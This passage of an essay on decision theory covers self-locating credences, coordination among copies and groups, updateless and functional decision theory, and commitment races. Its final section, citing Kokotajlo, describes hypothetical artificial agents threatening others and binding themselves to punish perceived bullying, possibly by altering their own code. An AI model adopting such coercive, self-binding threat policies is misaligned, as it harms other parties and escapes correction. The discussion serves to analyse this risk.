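In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

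F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora would behave exactly like this if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore model herself as in one of seven places, six of which are in Theodora's simulations. A thirder would then assign credence 6/7 to being simulated.

In advance, her policy is worth 2(1 − *p*) + 3F(*p*)², which is highest when *p* is about 0.88. With a credence of 6/7, CDT gives her no reason to depart from that policy once she expects to follow it. But the same is true of two other policies:

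| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Value in advance | Can CDT approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

Cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst policy, but it can still satisfy CDT. The expected-payoff curve is flat at its lowest point, just as it is at its highest, so small changes in the probability make almost no difference at either point.

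Many dependence functions can't come from any fixed number of simulations. For these, Cooper and colleagues propose a rule called generalised generalised thirding. The agent's credence that she is in a given place is proportional to the expected number of times that place occurs, multiplied by a weight for how strongly what happens there responds to small changes in her policy. She also assumes that her act may be altered before it takes effect there. Their main theorem is that CDT can approve a policy under this rule exactly when no small shift towards any act would increase the policy's value as judged in advance. Every policy that is best as judged in advance meets this condition.

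The theorem requires differentiable dependence functions, so slight changes in the agent's policy have smooth effects. It also assumes that the agent can randomize and that, once everyone's policies are fixed, each act is randomized independently. Cooper and colleagues prove that the approach can't cover every case in which the dependence jumps. They describe a problem in which CDT rules out the only optimal policy under any credences that meet two modest conditions. The conditions are that the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't occur.

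Cooper and colleagues also have to specify what "best in advance" means, because CDT's answer depends on when the agent plans, as it did for son of CDT. If the predictor uses the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends a one-boxing policy only if she plans before her birth, at a moment when she could somehow choose her own genes. They avoid the problem by using EDT's standard, which judges a policy by what happens given that the agent has it. Their theorem therefore reconciles CDT's choices with EDT's plan, which CDT would not always recommend.

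In some cases the credences explain why the plan is right, and in others they have merely been chosen to reproduce it. Even before anyone asks what he should do, the driver has good reason to give a probability of 0.6 to being at the first exit, because over many trips he would be there 60% of the times he reached an exit. When those credences support the plan he made in the bar, they give him a reason to follow it that he can accept on the road. The same goes for an agent who knows that a predictor has run a detailed simulation of her.

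Dorothea's case is different, since nobody has told her that Theodora simulates anyone. She could equally suppose that Theodora runs four simulations each time and ignores one of them. Her credence in being simulated would then be 8/9 instead of 6/7, yet CDT would approve the same three policies. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in general, infinitely many sets of weights are available and all lead to the same policies. If the credences were part of the explanation, we would expect it to matter which ones she held. The explanation seems to lie entirely in the shape of the dependence function, which the credences only translate into terms that CDT can use.

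Such a translation can still be useful. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) pairs CDT with compatible beliefs in algorithms that search for good plans by improving them step by step. These algorithms require only information about which small changes would help, although they may stop at a plan that isn't the best. That is not enough for a person who asks why she should follow the best plan, particularly if her credences have to conflict with what she sees. In the counterfactual mugging, the coin has visibly landed tails. CDT would still recommend paying the $100 if she gave a credence of ½ to being a simulation that the predictor runs after heads. Paying would then be worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, the same as the plan of paying was worth before the toss. But if she learns that the predictor relied on her DNA and simulated nobody, she no longer has grounds to think she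 might be a simulation, while the value of the plan stays the same.

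## Can one standard of consistency cover different agents?

The absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty are each one person choosing more than once. A good plan can also conflict with the choices of several people, even if they all want the same result and judge their evidence correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped to develop functional decision theory, described such a case in 2009.

An experimenter puts a woman to sleep and looks up a binary digit of pi that she has never calculated, which serves as a fair coin. If the digit is 1, he wakes 18 copies of her in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, he wakes 2 in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. He then asks everyone in a green room whether he should give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He goes ahead only if they all say yes. The copies care about their total winnings, which would be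 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 if the digit is 1 and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 if it is 0.

Waking in a green room is strong evidence of heads, since 18 of the 20 copies wake in green rooms after heads and only 2 after tails. Her credence in heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which changes the value of saying yes:

- Before she falls asleep: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −$20
- When she wakes in a green room: 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = $5.60

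In advance she wants all her copies to refuse, but each copy who wakes in a green room wants to accept. This conflict remains if the copies care only about paperclips, and a unanimous yes creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. Saying yes then has an expected value of −1 in advance and 0.6 on waking. Yudkowsky at first suspected that the conflict came from adding up the winnings of a varying number of friends, which this version doesn't involve.

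The case doesn't need copies either. Suppose twenty strangers each draw a marble from an urn, which holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones after heads and the reverse after tails. By ordinary conditionalization, anyone who draws green should become 90 per cent confident of heads. That confidence is a good guide to private bets. If everyone who drew green bet $1 on heads at even odds, the group would gain 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 2 = $8 on average. But it is a bad guide to the joint decision, because somebody draws green after either result. If people who draw green say yes, the experimenter gets his unanimous yes whether the coin lands heads or tails.

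The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that each person should take only a share of the responsibility for the result. She is one of 18 people who say yes after heads and one of 2 after tails, so saying yes is worth

0.9 × 12/18 + 0.1 × (−52)/2 = −$2

This has the same sign as the plan's value and is a tenth of its size. Updating gives heads more weight because heads puts more people in green rooms, and dividing the responsibility among them cancels that extra weight. The suggestion gives the right answer here, but it needs a justification. A follower of EDT expects the others to say yes if she does, so she has no obvious reason to count only a share of the result. A follower of CDT who expects the others to say yes thinks the result depends on her alone, and she too values saying yes at $5.60.

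Another response is to stop updating on where one has woken up. Someone who considers only people with exactly her present evidence could stay at 50 per cent, since at least one copy wakes in a green room either way. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects that a poor fit with EDT is not an epistemic reason to reject updating. The marble case supports this objection, because the strangers clearly should update and still face the same conflict. They can avoid the loss only by changing how they choose. If they all rank the joint plans from the standpoint they shared before drawing, they refuse, and each can see that refusing serves an aim she already has.

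### Copies and people who think alike

Copies who each care only about their own payoff have no shared total for a plan to maximize. Suppose that the agent and her exact copy in Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma are deterministic and have identical information. They will then make the same choice, so they get 2 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect. A follower of CDT still defects, because she can't influence what the other copy does. A follower of EDT cooperates, because her cooperation is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too.

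A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) cooperates for a different reason. She is choosing the output of a decision function that both copies run. If that output is "cooperate", both copies cooperate, although neither causes the other to do so. Levinstein and Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence.

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended this reasoning from copies to people who reason equally well, and called it superrationality. If a symmetrical problem has one rational answer, and every player is rational and knows that the others are too, they will all give that answer. Hofstadter concluded that they should compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike and pick the best, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means cooperating.

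He tried this on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that counted against all the others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned 6 × 5 + 13 × 1 = $43 and each cooperator earned 5 × 3 = $15. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

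A follower of CDT can agree with Hofstadter that rational players would all choose alike and say that they would all defect, since his premise is compatible with either uniform outcome. To choose between universal cooperation and universal defection, a player has to treat the others' answers as varying with her own, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to do that. Even a follower of EDT should cooperate only if the players are similar enough. If *m* is the chance that another player chooses as she does, cooperating is worth 3*m* and defecting *m* + 5(1 − *m*), so *m* must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and Hofstadter's friends were less alike than that.

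Superrational players needn't all perform the same act. Hofstadter imagined twenty people who could each claim a prize that would be awarded only if exactly one of them sent in a claim. If everyone reasons alike and doesn't randomize, either all of them send a claim or none does, so no one wins. Their best shared policy is for each to send a claim with probability 1/20. Exactly one claim then arrives with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 per cent. If they had a recognized way of telling themselves apart, such as alphabetical order, they could guarantee the prize by having only the first person claim it.

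In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit gave a general description of what goes wrong in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. The self-interest theory has this defect, since it implies that both prisoners should confess. Parfit didn't think this refuted the theory on its own terms, because it is a theory about what each person should do, and each prisoner does serve less time by confessing than she would have by staying silent.

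Parfit thought the same defect was a serious objection to common-sense morality. Suppose that each of two parents can save either her own child from a small harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both give priority to their own child, both children suffer the greater harm. A morality is meant for everyone to follow, so he held that it fails by its own standard if everyone does worse by following it. Whether decision theory fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore depends partly on whether it is meant as advice for one person or as a rule for everybody.

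Giving everyone the same aim removes the conflict between the parents, but it isn't always enough. The strangers with marbles share an aim and have sound evidence, but they still expect to lose $20 as a group if each of them acts on that evidence.

### A plan for every possible agent

In a note to his paper on binding, Meacham sketches a rule meant to coordinate different people as well as one person's acts at different times. A global comprehensive strategy (GCS) gives every possible agent a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to each decision problem she could face. Its global cohesive expected utility is

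GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) × Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) × u(wⱼ)

Here oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, the credences anyone should have without any evidence, and cr(oupᵢ) is the agent's credence that this candidate is correct. The worlds wⱼ, the utilities *u* and the colon have the same meanings as in Meacham's rules for one agent. The agent finds the GCS with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her. Meacham uses an objective ur-prior to avoid having to choose an agent whose priors to use, a task he calls awkward.

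The rule works well for the strangers with marbles. They all value the plan of refusing at $0 and the plan of accepting at −$20, so everyone who draws green refuses, despite being 90 per cent confident that the coin landed heads.

The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder test. With each year in prison counting as −1, the first prisoner ranks the plans for the pair like this:

- She confesses and he stays silent: 0
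- Both stay silent: −1
- Both confess: −5
- She stays silent and he confesses: −8

One prisoner ranks the plans by her own utilities, picks the one in which she confesses and the other stays silent, and so confesses. The other prisoner ranks the plans by his own utilities, picks the one in which he confesses and she stays silent, and also confesses. They each serve five years, although both would have preferred the plan in which they both stay silent. The formula contains an objective prior, but the utility function *u* is still that of whoever does the calculation, so the two prisoners follow different plans.

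The global rule can even do worse than Meacham's rule for individuals. Suppose again that each prisoner is 80 per cent confident that the other will choose as she does. On the evidential version of the individual rule, staying silent is worth −2.4 and confessing −4, so both stay silent. A global plan already specifies what the other prisoner does, so the first prisoner's silence gives her no further evidence about him, and she again chooses the plan in which only she confesses.

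The rule can fail even when agents share values, because two plans may be equally good. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both drivers can keep left or both can keep right, and either plan works equally well. If each driver may follow any of the best plans, one can keep left while the other keeps right, and they collide. In Satan's apple, Eve similarly has to settle on one permitted strategy, but two strangers also have to settle on the same one.

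### What do the agents have to share?

We can give the prisoners a common plan by replacing *u* with the sum of their utilities. Both staying silent is then worth −2, only one confessing −8 and both confessing −10, so they agree on silence. But this requires each prisoner to count the other's years in prison as if they were her own, and a rule about consistency gives a selfish prisoner no reason to do that. Adding the utilities also assumes that we can compare one person's utilities with another's, which standard decision theory doesn't require.

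Ignorance about which prisoner one will be can replace altruism. Suppose that each prisoner once knew there would be two prisoners, but not which of them she would be. Before she knows, the plan in which only one confesses is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−8) = −4 to her, while both staying silent is worth −1. Two selfish people would then both choose silence. To act on that choice later, however, each has to rank the plans as if she still didn't know which prisoner she was. Someone who had always known would have to rank them from a standpoint she never occupied.

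Being the same person isn't enough for consistency over time. Hedden's nobleman has one inheritance, but he wants different things done with it at 20 and at 60. If each self ranked plans covering both donations by his own desires, each would pick the plan in which only he gave, so both would give and the nobleman would still waste the whole inheritance.

Agents with the same values may also disagree about plans because they have different priors. Suppose two partners share a bank account and face the counterfactual mugging with rewarders and punishers. If one partner's prior for meeting a rewarder is 0.9 and the other's is 0.4, the first wants to pay and the second wants to refuse, although both want the account to grow.

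Economists connect common priors with betting. Suppose that Ann and Bob have the same prior, will each learn something different, and could agree to a bet that transfers *t* dollars from Bob to Ann, where *t* depends on what turns out to be true and may be negative. If both expect to gain from the bet whatever they learn, we can reason as follows:

1. Ann's expected gain is positive given each thing she might learn, so its average under the prior is positive: E(*t*) > 0.
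2. Bob's expected gain is also positive given each thing he might learn, so E(−*t*) > 0.
3. With a single prior, E(−*t*) = −E(*t*), so these can't both be true.

A common prior therefore rules out bets that both sides are always glad to accept. In the 1990s, economists proved a converse for cases with finitely many possibilities. If no common prior fits the agents' credences, there is some bet that all of them expect to win, whatever they learn.

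Suppose Ann gives H a credence of 0.9, Bob gives it 0.4, and neither will change their mind. Ann can buy a ticket from Bob for $65 that pays $100 if H is true, and each expects to gain $25. A third party could exploit them both, as the bookie did with the married couple. An agent who conditionalizes shares a prior with her later selves, so no bookie can set up such bets between them. This explains why conditionalization helps keep a plan stable, but it doesn't show that Ann and Bob ought to share a prior.

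A common prior also doesn't make people agree once they have learned different things. The strangers who draw red think heads is 10 per cent likely, while those who draw green think it is 90 per cent likely. The prior gives them one ranking of plans that they can all go back to, if they have some reason to do so.

Meacham's formula presupposes a common prior of this kind. If subjective Bayesians are right and several ur-priors are permissible, there may be no objective prior for it to use. Even if there is one, agents may disagree about what it is. Each agent then weights the candidates by her own current credences, *cr*, so the formula can still give different agents different results. If the two candidates are the partners' priors, an agent pays the mugger if her credence in the more trusting one is above 0.21 and refuses if it is below.

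### When one agent's choices conflict

Demski asks what makes many decision points belong to one agent. He thinks of an agent in nature as a large collection of parts that serve related purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and the heart pumps blood. The parts of an agent mostly don't work against each other. He concludes that when decision points share a purpose, good advice shouldn't set them against each other. He thinks this should persuade even people who prefer subjective-state calibration, the version of his calibration requirement that favours agents who update.

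One version of the principle uses Pareto-optimality. A decision procedure is Pareto-optimal for a set of decision points if no other procedure is better by the preferences at one point and at least as good by the preferences at all the others. If a procedure can be improved on in this way, Demski says the points are in conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, defecting is not Pareto-optimal, because both copies would get 2 instead of 1 if they cooperated.

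The test is less helpful when the decision points have different evidence. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent who has seen tails prefers to refuse, while an agent who has seen heads prefers the policy of paying. Neither policy is better for both, so the test permits either. In the green rooms case, the test can give the wrong answer. The experimenter consults only people in green rooms, who after updating all value accepting at $5.60 and refusing at $0. If the test counts only their preferences, it favours accepting, which was worth −$20 in advance. If it also counts people in red rooms, who value accepting at 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × (−52) = −$45.60, it permits both answers. To select refusing, the better plan in advance, the test would have to use the prior as well as people's updated preferences.

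Demski himself calls the Pareto version only one option, and is also interested in a version based on bargaining. *Geometric UDT*, a follow-up to his defence of open-minded updatelessness, combines updateless decision theory (UDT) with a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It divides the agent's prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent falls back on a policy π₀ of updating on everything. Otherwise, she chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of their gains:

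∏ₕ [EUₕ(π) − EUₕ(π₀)]

where EUₕ is expected utility according to hypothesis *h*.

Suppose that heads and tails are separate hypotheses that bargain over the agent's policy. In the usual mugging, the tails hypothesis can only lose $100 if the agent pays, so there is no deal. If the predictor also makes the reverse offer, asking for $100 after heads and paying $10,000 after tails to anyone who would have paid after heads, then a policy of paying both times gains each hypothesis $9,900, and there is a deal. The agent will give up money in one outcome to benefit herself in the other if she would do the same in that other outcome.

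In 2026, Demski connected this with uncertainty about values, or moral uncertainty. A hypothesis then represents something the agent might turn out to care about, and her policy should be Pareto-optimal across the hypotheses. If she has no such uncertainty, there is only one hypothesis, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility under her whole prior, as in ordinary UDT. If she treats every fact as relevant to what she should care about, Demski thinks she should update on everything. (One sentence of his essay says "updateful" for both extremes, but the conclusion makes clear that certainty about values goes with updatelessness.)

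He intends these two cases as the ends of a range. An agent may refuse the counterfactual mugging if what matters to her is her utility in the real world, because her moral uncertainty then includes uncertainty about which world is real. He adds that this account isn't fully worked out. The mugging in both directions suggests that the updating end of the range needs a qualification. Even if the heads and tails versions of the agent share no values, both gain from the policy of paying, so an agent who updates on everything and refuses isn't Pareto-optimal.

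Describing the result of a coin toss as a fact about values is also odd, because the woman who faces the mugger wants money just as much after tails as after heads. *Geometric UDT* suggests recasting uncertainty about values as uncertainty about which prior is correct, and a reader asked whether the correct prior would then depend on what one values. The proposal also does badly if two hypotheses have opposite utilities. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so a policy that makes neither worse off must give both a gain of zero. The product of the gains is therefore zero for every such policy, even one that would greatly help all the other hypotheses.

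Bargaining could give the two prisoners a joint plan without adding up their utilities. If both will confess unless they reach an agreement, staying silent together saves each of them four years, and the product of their gains is 4 × 4 = 16. No other joint plan gives a higher product, even if they can toss a coin to decide which of them confesses. Bargaining identifies a plan they could both accept, but it doesn't ensure that either will follow it, because a prisoner who expects the other to stay silent can still go free by confessing.

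### Guards and inmates

Copies don't always end up in identical situations. In a game described in *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, someone copies a deterministic agent and randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role, and they can't communicate. The guard gets 1 more than the inmate would in the same position:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
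|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

Before the copying, the agent is equally likely to end up in either role, so her policies are worth:

- Cooperate in both roles: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5
- Cooperate only as the inmate: 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 6 = 0.5
- Cooperate only as the guard: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5
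- Defect in both roles: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5

She wants both copies to cooperate. But the formula in the paper that introduced FDT has an agent consider what would happen if the decision function gave a different output for her own observation. The guard's input to that function is "I am the guard" and the inmate's is "I am the inmate". Since a function can give different outputs for different inputs, changing one output in the calculation leaves the other unchanged. The guard and the inmate each conclude that defecting is better whatever the other does, so they both defect and get 0 and −1. An agent who knew in advance that she would play this game would therefore not choose to follow that formula.

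Even if both outputs depend on some deeper computation that the copies share, the formula changes the output directly and so removes its dependence on that computation. UDT 1.0 has the same fault, which also explains the failure to coordinate two presses of a button. The agent instead has to choose the whole mapping from roles to acts, as she does under UDT 1.1.

The objection applies to the formula, not to every version of FDT. A footnote in the original paper states a preference for a version that ranks policies, and says that this makes a difference in some dilemmas with several agents. An update to the objection accepts this correction. Some copies could also coordinate without choosing whole policies. If their situations differed only in the colour of their rooms, each might prove that the reasoning for cooperating in a blue room also leads to cooperation in a red room once the colour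 words are swapped. Such a proof is harder to find if the roles have very different payoffs.

A ranking of policies coordinates the guard and the inmate because both inherited the same weighting of the two roles. Suppose that, before the copying, the agent gave the guard's payoff a weight of *q* and the inmate's 1 − *q*. Cooperating in both roles would be worth 3 + *q*, and having only the guard defect would be worth 6*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 5. If *q* is above 0.8, the second policy is better, and the inmate has to cooperate and accept −5 so that the guard can get 6. But if the two had always been separate people who cared only about themselves, each would favour the plan in which only they defect, as the two prisoners do under Meacham's global rule.

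### The race to commit first

Agents without a common origin can each choose the best policy and still disagree about whose policy should give way. Suppose that Ann can cheat Bob and Bob can then punish her at some cost to himself:

| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | 0 | 0 |
| Ann cheats, Bob lets it go | 2 | −2 |
| Ann cheats, Bob punishes her | −2 | −3 |

If Bob decides only after Ann has cheated, he lets it go, so she cheats. If Ann can predict what he will do, he would rather have a policy of punishing, because she would then be honest. An updateless Bob keeps to that policy, which removes his inconsistency over time. But an updateless Ann can reason the same way. If she will cheat whatever she predicts, and Bob can predict this, punishing her only leaves him worse off. Two pairs of policies are therefore stable: Ann is honest and Bob would punish cheating, or Ann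 cheats and Bob lets it go. If each holds out for the pair they prefer, Ann cheats, Bob punishes her, and both do worse than under either pair.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the danger that arises when agents choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts and ignore whether someone created their present options by bullying them. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Each therefore wants to commit before the other decides what to do.

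Which agent is first in such a race depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it commits itself, not on which acts earlier. An agent that works out a rival's commitment before making its own has to respond to it, even if the rival acts later. This gives an agent a reason to commit itself before it has thought very hard. *The Commitment Races problem* compares the result to the centipede game, in which players would do well together by continuing but each has a reason to stop early. Similarly, the agents in a commitment race would all benefit from learning more before committing themselves, but each may gain by committing while it still knows little. Soto's trapped priors are an extreme case, in which an agent's prior leads it to avoid the thinking that would correct that prior.

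Trying to be fair doesn't remove the danger, because agents may commit themselves to different standards of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that both decide to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. These standards can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose that two heirs are dividing ten acres of land and get nothing if they fight. The first can use all ten acres, but the second can use only five. The solutions are:

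- **Nash:** five acres each, because 5 × 5 is the largest product available.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** about 6.67 acres for the first heir and 3.33 for the second, which gives each two thirds of the most they could use.

If the first heir insists on 6.67 acres and the second on five, their demands total 11.67 acres. Each thinks the other is the bully, and they fight.

One objection is that sensible agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that agents are under pressure to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that people manage to live together without many threats or costly fights. He replies that humans find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program might do so by altering its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it is fortunate that she couldn't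 bind herself to it. He presents the argument tentatively and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution in April 2025 that depended on agents being able to avoid simulating each other until they had committed themselves. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. This left the more modest claim that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two agents' commitments from leading to disaster.

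The second heir could limit the damage, as a driver in Chicken can, by making bullying unprofitable. If she accepted the demand for 6.67 acres with a probability just below three quarters and fought otherwise, the first heir would expect slightly less than five acres, so he would gain nothing by asking for more than the Nash solution gives him. She would expect about 2.5 acres, which is better than the certain fight she would face if she always refused. As in Chicken, the policy may fail if he has already committed to punishing any resistance.
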